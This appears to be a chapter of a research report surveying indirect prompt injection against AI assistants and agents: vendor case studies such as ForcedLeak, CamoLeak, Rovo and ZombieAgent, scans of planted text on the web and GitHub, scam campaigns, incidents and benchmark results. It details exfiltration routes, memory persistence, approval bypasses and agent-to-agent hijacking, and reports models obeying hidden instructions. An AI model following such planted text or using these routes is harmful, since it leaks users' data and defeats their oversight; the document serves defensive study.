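Salesforce sells software for keeping customer records, and its Agentforce product lets companies build agents that work on those records. A feature called Web-to-Lead puts a form on a company's public website and stores each submission as a possible sale. In the ForcedLeak attack, which Noma also found, the attacker put instructions in the form. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that the instructions could make an agent leak sensitive customer data. According to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025), the flaw affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead enabled. An attacker needed neither an account nor an employee's email address.

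The data could leave through an expired internet domain that Salesforce still trusted. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Noma told Salesforce about the flaw on 28 July 2025. By 8 September, Salesforce had recovered the domain and stopped its agents from sending data to untrusted addresses, but strangers could still write in the form. Hackread also passes on advice to check existing leads for unusual submissions, since hostile text could have been in the records for months.

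Slack AI answers questions by searching a workplace's messages, including those in public channels the user has never joined. In August 2024, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* described how an attacker could use this to steal a secret from a private channel. The attacker needed access to the workplace's Slack, as a disgruntled colleague might have. The researchers, acting as the attacker, posted instructions in a public channel with no other members. When a developer asked Slack AI for an access key stored in a private channel, the search returned both the key and the instructions. Slack AI followed the instructions and showed the developer a false error message with a link that contained the key. Clicking the link sent the key to the attacker.

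The answer cited the developer's private message as its source but not the attacker's post, so the developer would have struggled to work out what happened. Slack at first judged the evidence insufficient and replied that all members can search public channels by design. That reply addressed who may read a post, but the complaint was that a post could direct the assistant's answer. Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* describes the problem as phishing, which is narrower than the theft PromptArmor had demonstrated.

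On the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack AI began reading uploaded files. An attacker outside the workspace might then have been able to carry out the attack through a malicious PDF that an employee downloaded and shared in Slack. PromptArmor considered this highly likely but hadn't tested it, because it had finished testing before the change.

### Code repositories and tickets

GitHub Copilot Chat answers developers' questions about code, including changes that strangers have proposed. It runs with the permissions of whoever is asking, according to *GitHub Copilot Flaw Exposed Private Code in CamoLeak* (Underhill, 2025). An attacker could hide a comment in a proposed change to a public project, wait for a developer to ask Copilot about the change, and gain access to the developer's private code.

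The attack sent the data out in image requests through Camo, the service GitHub uses to fetch outside images. Nudge Security's *CamoLeak* (2025) explains that these requests complied with the browser's policy on permitted sources, much as the requests through Teams and Bing did in the attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Legit Security, which found the flaw in June 2025, reports in its own *CamoLeak* that GitHub fixed it by turning off images in Copilot Chat. The attack could also make Copilot recommend malicious code. Turning off images would not by itself prevent that, because recommendations reach the developer as text.

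Cursor, the coding assistant that leaked credentials after reading a support ticket, had another flaw that undermined the user's approval of commands. The Hacker News reported in January 2026 that Cursor implicitly trusted certain built-in commands. Hostile text could make Cursor use these commands to change the settings under which other programs ran. When the user later approved a familiar, harmless-looking command, it ran the attacker's code, and the user had no way of knowing that it would.

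An attack on one project can also reach everyone who installs its software. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a flaw in the automated workflows that Google used for Gemini CLI, its coding agent. Anyone who could open a public bug report could have taken over the project's repository and then tampered with the software Google distributed. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

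Atlassian's Rovo is an assistant that works across Jira, a ticketing program, and Confluence, which stores company documents. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploaded a file containing hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo added the contents of tickets and documents to a web address belonging to the attacker and opened it. This worked even with web search disabled, because the setting removed Rovo's search tool but left the tool for opening results. Someone who returned to the chat later would have seen only the suggested ticket updates.

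PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked the firm and assigned a case number but sent nothing further in more than two months, so PromptArmor published while Rovo was still vulnerable. Most other products in these reports were no longer vulnerable when their flaws were published. Rovo administrators who had switched off web search had good reason to think they had blocked that route.

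### Connectors and add-on skills

A single connector can let outsiders both plant instructions for an agent and read the data it leaks. Invariant Labs, a security firm, demonstrated this in May 2025 with GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol. A user asked a coding agent to look through the bug reports on a public project. One report contained hostile instructions, which led the agent to copy information from the user's private projects into a public one. The server had no bug to patch, since the user had given the agent access to both kinds of project. Invariant advised limiting an agent to one project per session.

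Add-on skills and plugins are harder to defend against because users install them for the agent to follow. Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for working with the files on a person's computer. In January 2026, the firm that later reported the Rovo flaw showed that a document posing as a skill could make Cowork upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork's sandbox blocked most outside addresses but allowed Anthropic's own service, so the files again left through the vendor's trusted service. The Hacker News reports a similar attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a malicious plugin from a marketplace bypassed the user's approval and stole files. Teaching models to separate instructions from data would help little here, so companies would do better to vet plugins as they vet other software.

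Data from a connected account can also leak through parts of the service that customers never see. ChatGPT runs code in isolated containers, which could not communicate directly but could all reach one internal service for installing software. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that Check Point Research could leave text on that service from one account and read it from another. The victim first had to bring in a prompt or shared conversation that told ChatGPT to look there. ChatGPT then followed the instructions the attacker had left, fetched email from the victim's connected Gmail account and put it on the service for the attacker to collect, while answering an ordinary question. The data moved between two parts of OpenAI's system, so it could not be seen from the customer's own network. OpenAI has closed the route.

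### Images, voice and encrypted text

Some attacks work because the model receives something different from what the user sees or a filter checks. Many products shrink large images before passing them to the model. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes an attack that exploits this with images that look harmless at full size but reveal instructions once shrunk. The attack worked on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant, and on Genspark, another company's assistant. One remedy is to show the user the shrunken image that the model will receive.

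Gemini's voice assistant had a similar problem with what it read aloud. SafeBreach, a security firm, attacked it through phone notifications, which can carry text from anyone able to message the user. The routes included WhatsApp and Slack (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*). IT之家, a Chinese technology site, gives more detail in *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒”* (2026). Gemini didn't read hyperlinks aloud, so an attacker could hide one question in a link and leave a harmless one for the user to hear. When the user said yes, Gemini treated the answer as consent to the hidden request. Another version put the hidden request in a language the user couldn't read.

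The attack could operate devices in the user's home or change phone numbers in their contacts, which would make later fraud easier. Google received the report in August 2025 and reduced the risk in mid-November by improving the classifiers that screen content. SafeBreach published its findings in June 2026. The case is a warning that human confirmation protects users only if they see or hear exactly what they are approving. Having Gemini name the action before taking it would address this problem more directly than a better classifier.

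Encryption can hide instructions from a filter that checks only incoming text. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (August 2026) described an attack in which the assistant Grok received encrypted hostile instructions and decrypted them in its own code sandbox. The attack leaked full chat histories without the user clicking anything. A product therefore also needs to treat the output of its own tools as untrusted.

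### Messages between agents

Once models write to other models, hostile text can spread without anyone resending it. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this in 2024 with Morris II, named after an early internet worm. They tested it on email assistants they had built themselves using models including Gemini Pro and GPT-4, so there was no product to fix. A hostile email made the assistant copy the hostile text into the messages it wrote, so that the next recipient's assistant would do the same. The assistants could also send spam or leak personal data.

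*Prompt Infection*, by Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari, applied the same idea to a group of cooperating agents later that year. Each infected agent copied the hostile prompt into its message to the next, so an agent that never read outside text could still receive the prompt from another agent. Lee and Tiwari found that labelling messages as coming from another agent reduced the spread when combined with other defences. The labels depend on the model following them, a weakness that Ye and colleagues later found in role tags.

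Messages between agents were also the weak point in a live project, the repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, which other companies use to build agents. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how one agent there analysed bug reports from the public, while a second wrote code to fix bugs. The second agent started only when an owner, member or collaborator of the project posted a certain command. Because the first agent posted its comments from an account with collaborator status, an attacker could write a bug report that made it post the command and start the second agent.

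The check on who posted the command worked, since the command did come from a collaborator's account. The second agent could read the bug report too, and it had that account's access token and credentials for Google's cloud service. It was supposed to run only two approved programs, but those programs could launch others. Lisichkin used that to run his own code and steal the token.

Lisichkin had found an earlier version of the weakness in a different pair of agents. An attacker could use it to make a malicious change look approved by reviewers, but a person still had to accept the change. Google strengthened the project's security but declined to pay a reward because the attack relied on deceiving someone. The weekend after that first discovery, the project added the new pair of agents, which had the same weakness and more powerful credentials. In June 2026, Google deleted three of the automated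 workflows. Lisichkin's firm, Pillar Security, recommends giving each agent its own account and using a start signal that outsiders' text can't produce.

Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The flaw was in a live project, but it is less clear where the attack was demonstrated. Lisichkin tested the first version on his own copy of the set-up, and The Hacker News was still waiting for Pillar to explain where it had run the later demonstration when it published *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026). The demonstrations are not evidence of a real attack or a compromised release. The token's permissions are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether someone who stole it could have changed the main code directly.

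Lisichkin's results with the model resembled the ReLeak team's with Copilot. The model at first ignored the planted instructions, but it followed them when he presented the hand-off to the second agent as a routine step under the project's guidelines.

### Stored memory and a worked multi-channel attack

Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack called SpAIware in September 2024. Hostile text on a web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT's Mac app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker through image requests. OpenAI blocked this way of sending out data, but text from outside sources could still plant memories.

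SpAIware was a multi-channel attack because it got in through a web page, stayed in the assistant's memory and sent data out through image requests. An attack is multi-channel if it uses different routes for at least two of four jobs: bringing hostile text into the context window, storing it for later, spreading it to other systems or people, and getting the result out. A route is the service that does the job, such as email, a calendar, the assistant's memory or a web request.

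By this definition, the Gemini calendar flaw was a single-channel attack, because the instructions arrived in one calendar event and the data left in another. GeminiJack was multi-channel, because the instructions arrived in a document and the data left through an image request. The 2024 attack on Slack AI was also multi-channel. Most data thefts will count as multi-channel, since outsiders can often write in one place and read in another, so the label is a poor measure of sophistication.

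Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a more demanding attack, on ChatGPT working as a personal assistant with access to the user's Gmail account. Here, using separate routes also helps the attack get past separate defences. OpenAI had three rules in place. ChatGPT could open a web address only exactly as given, so it couldn't add private data to one. A chat that had used a connector couldn't then use memory. And ChatGPT couldn't open an attacker's web address if the address came from memory.

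In the persistent version of the attack, the user shared a file that the attacker had written. The file made ChatGPT save two instructions in its memory: to read a certain email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and to remember any sensitive information the user shared. In later chats, ChatGPT read its memory before opening Gmail, which the second rule allowed. The attacker's web addresses were in the email, not in memory, so the third rule didn't apply either.

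ChatGPT also followed the first rule, because it opened each address exactly as written. The attacker had supplied many fixed addresses, and the order in which ChatGPT opened them revealed the private data. Choosing one of N addresses can convey log₂ N bits, so each choice from 32 addresses can convey five bits, or roughly one letter. Even a single address can convey one bit, depending on whether ChatGPT opens it. A ban on changing addresses can therefore slow a theft, but it can't prevent one while the assistant can choose which addresses to open.

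Each channel carried only part of the attack:

| Channel | What passed through it | Why a filter there could miss the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Shared file | Instructions to save two memories | Radware made the instructions look legitimate, and the file needed no web address |
| Memory | A standing instruction to read an email | It resembles a user's preference and contains no address to block |
| Email | Fixed addresses and instructions for using them | It contains no stolen data, and the text can be hidden from the user |
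| Web requests | A series of unaltered addresses | No single request contains a readable secret, and the requests come from OpenAI's servers, outside the company's network |

A filter on the email has the best chance of catching the attack, because the email contains the instructions for the theft. But removing that email would leave the instruction in memory, where the next email could use it. The attacker could presumably also control the attack remotely, changing its goal by sending a new email with the same subject line.

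Stopping the whole attack requires labels like those in FIDES, which would have to stay attached to text even after it is saved to memory. If ChatGPT's memory had marked the saved instruction as coming from an outside file, other software could have prevented it from triggering a search of the user's mail. With such labels, the assistant would also refuse some useful requests, such as remembering a supplier's instructions from a document and acting on them a week later.

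Radware also demonstrated a version that spread. The hostile email made ChatGPT collect addresses from the user's inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which then emailed the same attack to each address. Unlike in Morris II, the model didn't copy the hostile text itself. This gives defenders another chance to stop the attack, because a mail provider may notice one sender distributing many identical messages.

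Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025. The company that handles OpenAI's vulnerability reports reproduced the attack within days, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. Radware doesn't explain what OpenAI changed. In another demonstration, which didn't require sending data out of ChatGPT, the researchers altered a medical history stored in its memory, which led it to give harmful advice.

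## Field measurements of what attackers do

Demonstrations show that planted text can take over an assistant, but not how often anyone plants it. In 2026, two teams searched copies of the public web for such text, and a third searched GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. All three found a good deal of text written for AI models, but very little of it tried to steal anything. None could search company email, where EchoLeak and ReLeak began.

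### Planted text on the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages a month. Google's researchers first looked for well-known injection phrases. Most matches came from articles and papers about prompt injection, so the researchers had Gemini judge whether each suspicious passage belonged to the text around it, then checked the results by hand.

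Many of the remaining injections were pranks, such as a hidden request that assistants change their tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context or favour their business over its rivals, while others wanted to keep AI off their pages. One tried to send AI agents to a second page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were attempts to obtain private data, and several were commands to delete everything on the user's computer. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. It also found no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

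The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google takes this growth as a sign of rising interest and expects it to continue. But Google didn't publish the counts needed to rule out chance, which could easily explain a rise from 25 cases to 33 but not one from 2,500 to 3,300.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases. After review, they confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as real injections. They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, for a total of 15,387. Only the Common Crawl results can be used to estimate how common injections are, because the Censys and Shodan searches returned only pages that already contained a suspicious phrase. The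 12,075 injections from Common Crawl amount to about 10 per million addresses and came from 285 of 24.8 million websites.

The site's own operator wrote 81% of the Common Crawl injections, typically to address programs that copy or summarise the site. Visitors' comments accounted for less than 2%. Instructions planted in someone else's page, which would be closer to the attack on Dana, were unusual.

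Over half of the 15,387 injections tried to make the model produce rubbish, such as random numbers. About 4,100 told AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and 3,100 tried to expose bots by getting them to do something a person wouldn't. Some 1,500 sought better reviews, citations or other promotion. Only 13 tried to extract secrets or system instructions. (An injection can have more than one aim.)

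Copying was common, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that defenders start with those templates. That would remove most of the injections, but it wouldn't stop a thief who wrote a new message for one company. The team also found that 99% of injections told the model to abandon its task. That figure is partly a result of the method, because many of the phrases they searched for are instructions to abandon the task.

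The team tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages, supplied in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate, 8%, was for small models given the page as plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden. Closed commercial models followed the injection in 0.6% of runs. Rates were lowest for raw pages, but these are understated because about a quarter of those runs failed with errors, which the team attributes to pages too long for some models. In six runs, the model recognised the injection and still followed it.

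The test covered only summaries, so it can't show whether an agent with tools would have acted on the same text. It does suggest that most such text on the public web poses little danger to a good model doing a simple task.

### Hidden text on GitHub

GitHub is a better place to look for attacks on companies, because agents there read bug reports from strangers and often hold credentials. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) checked 142.7 million items. About 95 million were issues (bug reports or requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes), covering every public one created from June to September 2026. The rest, including comments, came from a partial archive going back to August 2025. Both researchers work at Radware, the security vendor behind ZombieAgent.

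The researchers first searched one month of GitHub items for particular phrases, but 116 of the 123 candidates they reviewed were false alarms, many of them from people discussing or testing prompt injection. They then searched for concealed text instead. GitHub lets people include notes that it never displays, but an agent that reads the raw text receives them.

About 4.9 million items contained hidden text. One model screened them and a stronger model rechecked the items the first had flagged, leaving 13,141. In 60% of those, GitHub had copied all the hidden text from the project's own form, so counting them would have wrongly attributed the text to whoever filled in the form. Reviewers read the other 5,251 individually and judged that 2,281 contained text addressed to AI, or about 16 per million items overall.

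Only 43 of the 2,281 were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items overall. The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but the human reviewers agreed with only 32 of those labels and found 11 attacks that the model had put in another category. A count based on the model's labels would have been about 24 times too high, which is a good reason to be wary of attack statistics taken straight from a detection product.

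The monthly figures come from the full set of new issues and pull requests. The table gives the number of findings, with the rate per million items in brackets.

| Use of the hidden text | Whole study | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects steering their own agents | 1,519 | 35 (1.9) | 297 (10.1) |
| Steering what someone's AI writes | 374 | 40 (2.1) | 74 (2.5) |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | 43 (2.3) | 77 (2.6) |
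| Attacks | 43 | 15 (0.8) | 4 (0.1) |
| Total | 2,281 | 133 (7.0) | 452 (15.4) |

The overall rate more than doubled in four months, but nearly all of the increase came from projects steering their own agents rather than from attacks. Without that category, the rate was 5.2 per million in June and 5.3 in September, although it roughly doubled in August. Eleven of June's 15 attacks came from one account on one day. Without those 11, the monthly counts from June to September were four, five, eight and four, which is too few to show a trend.

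Projects steer their agents with hidden notes because several agents may be working on the same list of tasks. In one project, an agent that wants a task posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and rereads the discussion. The agent that posted the first claim gets the task. Other notes record what an agent has finished or list what an AI reviewer should include.

These notes are harmless in themselves, but anyone who can comment can post an identical one. Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes, in ten projects, that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge code or a skipped check. An outsider who forged one might get unsafe code accepted. The researchers found no attack that copied a project's real notes, and they didn't test whether the agents check who wrote a note. They recommend such a check, but it may not be enough on its own. Lisichkin got past one in Google's Agent Development Kit by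 making a trusted agent post the command for him.

### The 43 attacks

In 19 of the attacks, the attacker tried to steal secrets such as access tokens. In 16, the attacker tried to get the agent to do them a favour. These include the 11 from a single account, which asked any agent that took on a task to follow the account and promote its projects. In the other eight, the attacker tried to forge an agent's verdict, for instance with a fake note that a report had already passed review.

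The attackers often chose their targets carefully. More than half of the attacks addressed an agent that the project itself ran, and 19 targeted projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had read the project's configuration first.

One of the nine targeted Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, in July 2026. A maintainer would have seen an ordinary bug report about a crash. The hidden part was addressed to the agent that looks for duplicate reports and was written to look like part of its maintenance routine. It told the agent to use the command line to copy the project's access token, in disguised form, to a place from which a later step might publish it. The attack relied on the agent treating a stranger's report as if it came from the project, and having access to a token it didn't need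 to find duplicates. Nothing in the study indicates that it worked.

Researchers probably made some of the 43 attempts, so the number of criminal attempts could be well below that. Six sent data to services that security testers commonly use to prove that an attack ran, and several targeted projects that pay for reports of flaws. Nakibly and Babo still count them as attacks because those services can receive real secrets.

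Few of the attacked projects seem to have noticed the attacks. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the attacks were still in place, and only one project had removed the hostile item. Closing a bug report doesn't delete its text, so an agent that consults old reports could still read it.

### What happened when researchers replayed them

Nakibly and Babo gave all 43 attacks to five models acting as the kind of agent each attack had targeted. The tools were fake and only recorded what the model tried to do. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never complied, and neither did OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, complied with eight attacks, or 19%. It complied with none when the researchers removed the hidden text.

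The result for Luna matters more than an average over the five models would. An agent that reads every new bug report has to be cheap to run, so a small, fast model is a natural choice. That agent is also the one strangers can reach most easily.

Luna followed half of the attempts to forge a verdict but only four of the 19 attempts at theft, and the Gemini CLI attack was not among the four. An attacker who forges a verdict has the agent do its usual work, such as applying a label, but supplies the wrong answer. Models in other experiments also complied more often with routine-looking requests than with destructive ones.

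The four perfect scores are not conclusive. Each model faced each attack only once, and even if the trials were independent, zero successful attacks in 43 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The researchers also wrote their own short instructions for the agents, and a real project's instructions might make its agent safer or easier to fool.

Opus returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, compared with six when the hidden text was removed. Not answering protects the token, but a stranger could stop the agent from processing a report simply by including something alarming in it.

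Removing hidden notes before the agent reads them would have stopped every successful attack in the replay. It would also have deleted the notes that projects use to run their own agents, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only notes from outsiders.

The scan may have missed some attacks, because Luna, which was also used in the replay, did the first screening of the 4.9 million items. The researchers told it to treat the hidden text strictly as data, but if any text persuaded Luna that it was harmless, no reviewer saw it.

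### Businesses that plant memories

Over 60 days, Microsoft's security team (2026) found at least 50 different prompts in links in email traffic, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a memory favourable to the company in the reader's AI assistant.

The companies had put the prompts behind buttons for summarising a page with AI. Each button was a link that opened the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Reprompt and SearchLeak used the same kind of link.

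Every case involved a real business, including one security vendor. Ready-made tools for adding such buttons are freely available and marketed as a way to get cited by AI. Microsoft counted distinct prompts, so nobody knows how many people clicked or how many memories changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time.

The harm in these cases could be considerable even though no data leaves the company. If Dana asks her assistant for a shortlist of suppliers, it may favour one whose article she summarised weeks earlier. She would have little reason to suspect the bias, and her administrators would struggle to find it because Copilot's audit log doesn't record changes to memory.

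This is the closest match in the field evidence to the multi-channel attacks in the demonstrations. The text arrives through a link, stays in memory and takes effect in a later conversation. Marketers use this technique, perhaps because they gain from a small bias spread over many readers and don't need to extract data.

### Scams aimed at agents

Security firms have published more alarming collections of examples. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, listed 12 cases from its monitoring of the web and examined another in more detail. That case was a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount, which contained 24 attempts, hidden in different ways, to make an AI system that reviews ads approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad review system in actual use.

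Attackers in Unit 42's cases mostly used old techniques, and have changed where they put them more than how they word them. In 85% of its detections, the text relied on persuasion, such as claims of special authority or the characters supposedly exempt from the rules that were familiar from early chatbot jailbreaks.

Unit 42 classified 14% of its detections as attempts to destroy data and rated that category critical. The rating reflects the damage an instruction would do if it worked, so hidden text telling AI to delete its database counts as critical even if it was written as a joke. Google saw similar commands and attributed them mostly to experiments and pranks. The two organisations may be describing much the same text differently.

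The same difficulty affects *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani's report from the security firm Forcepoint. Its ten examples include a demand for a secret key and an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, but also a request for a poem about corn and an instruction to add the word "cows" to summaries. Sewani concludes that real-world actions follow in every case, but the report documents no agent that took one. He also infers from shared wording that the people writing the payloads use organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found the same few templates all over the web and saw no evidence of coordination, so people may be copying one another. The page with the $5,000 instruction also appears in Unit 42's report, so adding up the examples in both reports would count it twice.

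The best evidence of scammers with a workable plan for making money came in July 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns found by the security firm Zscaler. In the first, a website posed as software documentation and told coding agents to fix an error by using cryptocurrency to buy a $3 licence key, which was fake. The second promoted a fake copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Both campaigns manipulated search results to bring agents to their pages.

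SC Media reports that Zscaler linked the person behind the first campaign to ten code repositories connected with similar sites. The sites asked for small payments for things like market analyses. Small amounts suit this kind of fraud because a company might let an agent spend $3 without approval.

Zscaler tested the sites on its own agent with 26 models, four of which made the payment. In the DeBank test, two models classified the false site as genuine, but neither did so when also given the real site for comparison. The two campaigns are good evidence of criminal intent, but not of losses. The OECD incident database entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) attributes financial losses to them, but its summary is AI-generated, and the only payments in Infosecurity Magazine's account came from Zscaler's test agent.

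*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are now developing tools for indirect prompt injection. If those tools work, attackers will need less skill, and injected text on the web may start to look more like the careful attacks on GitHub.

### Confirmed incidents and losses

In July 2025, an outsider got a change into the public code of Amazon Q's extension for a popular code editor. The change added a prompt with instructions for the coding assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the change in an official release, but later said that a syntax error had kept the code from running and that no customer's systems had changed.

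This was a real attack on an actual product, and it failed at the last step because of a mistake. The prompt reached users inside an official update, so searching websites or bug reports would not have found it. A model that treated every web page as untrusted might still have followed it. Ordinary controls on who can change the product's code would have helped.

Other confirmed incidents also mix prompts with conventional hacking. The theft through the AiXBT trading agent and TeamPCP's attacks were both quite different from the attack on Dana.

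Reports of larger thefts in 2026 mostly concern attackers who ran AI agents themselves. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes one operator who used agents to automate more than 100 attacks, breached 27 organisations and stole over 600,000 card records. The victims may not have given an AI assistant access to any of their systems or data.

A campaign against Latin American banks used direct jailbreaks, according to findings by the security firm Straiker reported in Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks*. The attackers allegedly got past the models' restrictions by claiming to be an authorised red team, meaning security staff who test a system with its owner's permission. When a model still refused, they switched to attack code they had already written. Straiker found a database with thousands of records,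 including account details and passwords. The campaign reportedly targeted more than 400 organisations, but nobody has confirmed that all of them were breached.

If Straiker is right, criminals still find it worthwhile to type a false story into a chat box, so attackers probably haven't moved on from direct jailbreaks. A criminal who controls the agent also gets feedback from it, which someone who plants text in an email usually doesn't.

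The lack of identified victims in the scans and scam reports is stronger evidence against payment fraud than against data theft. A company will probably notice money lost to a false payment, even if it never works out why it was lost. It may not notice that its assistant has sent a contract to a stranger, because the request seemed to come from someone authorized to make it and the contract is still in its folder.

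### What the scans miss

The largest gap in these measurements is private email. A hostile web page works only if an agent visits it, whereas an attacker can send an email straight to a chosen employee whose assistant can open company files. An attacker who wanted those files would have little reason to put the instructions on a public page where researchers could find them. Microsoft's study covered email traffic, but it examined links that open AI assistants, not the text of messages. The measurements also don't cover shared documents, calendar entries, support tickets and chat channels, which were the entry points in most of the demonstrations on enterprise products.

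Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, because it skips pages that require a login or forbid crawling. Google plans to study those sites separately. A hostile website can also keep its instructions out of the archive by showing them only to visitors that look like AI agents.

Another limitation is that both web scans looked for known phrases, mostly in English, so they would find the crude attacks that good models already refuse but could miss better-written ones. EchoLeak and ReLeak both worked with emails that read like ordinary business mail, which needs no suspicious phrase. The scan results would therefore look much the same whether cost keeps most attackers to crude copies of earlier attacks or skilled attackers are active and write better.

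The GitHub scan avoids that weakness but counts only hidden text. In Unit 42's sample of the web, 38% of injections were visible. If attackers on GitHub behave similarly, the scan missed a substantial share of their attempts. It also covers only a small sample of recent comments and doesn't include program files or instruction files for agents.

The frequency of injections seems to depend heavily on how much the sender stands to gain. Zhang and colleagues, cited by Nakibly and Babo, found hidden injections in about 1% of real CVs, roughly a thousand times the public web's rate of 10 per million addresses. Job candidates have a strong motive, they know that software may read what they send, and hiding a line of text takes almost no effort. A supplier bidding for a contract is in much the same position, so the web rate could be a very poor guide to Dana's inbox.

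None of the scans counted direct jailbreaks either, so they can't show whether indirect attacks are replacing direct ones. To measure that, researchers would need records from the companies that run the assistants. Microsoft and Google already filter incoming text for injections and could publish how many messages per million their filters flag and how many of those human reviewers confirm.

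## Controlled tests of current models and defences in office tasks

The attacks that Nakibly and Babo replayed rarely worked on good models, but a determined attacker would write better ones. In controlled tests, researchers supply better attacks, give an agent a known task and count how often the attacks succeed. They can also switch a defence on or off and measure the difference. In the latest tests, attack success rates range from almost zero to more than 90%, sometimes for the same model.

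### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, released in November 2026, tests agents on long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The firm started from GDPval, a set of realistic work tasks that OpenAI published in 2025, and used software to insert attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in the real world. The attacks are designed to do serious damage, such as stealing data, installing ransomware or changing systems without permission.

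PromptArmor ran 22 models, all at medium effort, a setting that limits how long a model reasons. The table gives ten of the results.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | 0.2–4.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | 1.4–7.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | 3.8–11.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | 5.8–14.2% |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | 10.1–20.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 30.5% | 24.0–37.0% |
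| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 26.6–40.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | 26.6–40.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 42.9–57.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.4–95.4% |

The intervals show how much chance could have affected each result. Astra did 2.4 percentage points better than Fable 5.2, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2, and it cannot explain the gap between any of the top five and Grok 4.5.

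The uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals suggest. Every published rate is consistent with a total of 210 results per model, and the intervals are about as wide as 210 independent results would give. But PromptArmor labels the results "k=5", which suggests 42 cases with five runs each. Runs of the same case are not independent, because an attack that succeeds once against a model is likely to succeed again. The intervals also don't reflect how much these tasks and attacks differ from those a particular company will face.

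PromptArmor sells services for assessing the risks of AI products, so it benefits when companies worry about those risks. It also advertises FrontierBreach's high attack success rates as a strength, and describes it as the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. A test designed to beat good models is useful for finding weaknesses, but it will overstate how often an ordinary attack works. The comparison between models is more trustworthy, unless PromptArmor developed its attacks against only some of them.

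That comparison gives some support to the view that better models will resist injection. Astra's attack success rate is less than a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Grok's fell from 91.4% in version 4.5 to 33.3% in version 4.7, and Meta's fell from 38.6% with Muse Spark 1.1 to 15.2% with Muse Wonder. But a newer model isn't always safer. Half the attacks succeeded against Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 31.4% against Kimi K3.

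### Competitions and developers' own tests

Earlier benchmarks were much simpler. InjecAgent, from early 2024, gave a model a tool result containing a planted instruction and checked which tool the model tried to use next. AgentDojo, from later that year, provided simulated mail, banking, travel and workplace chat, so researchers could measure both whether the attack worked and whether the agent finished the user's task. Researchers still use AgentDojo to compare defences, but developers need harder tests for their best models. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models score too well on them.

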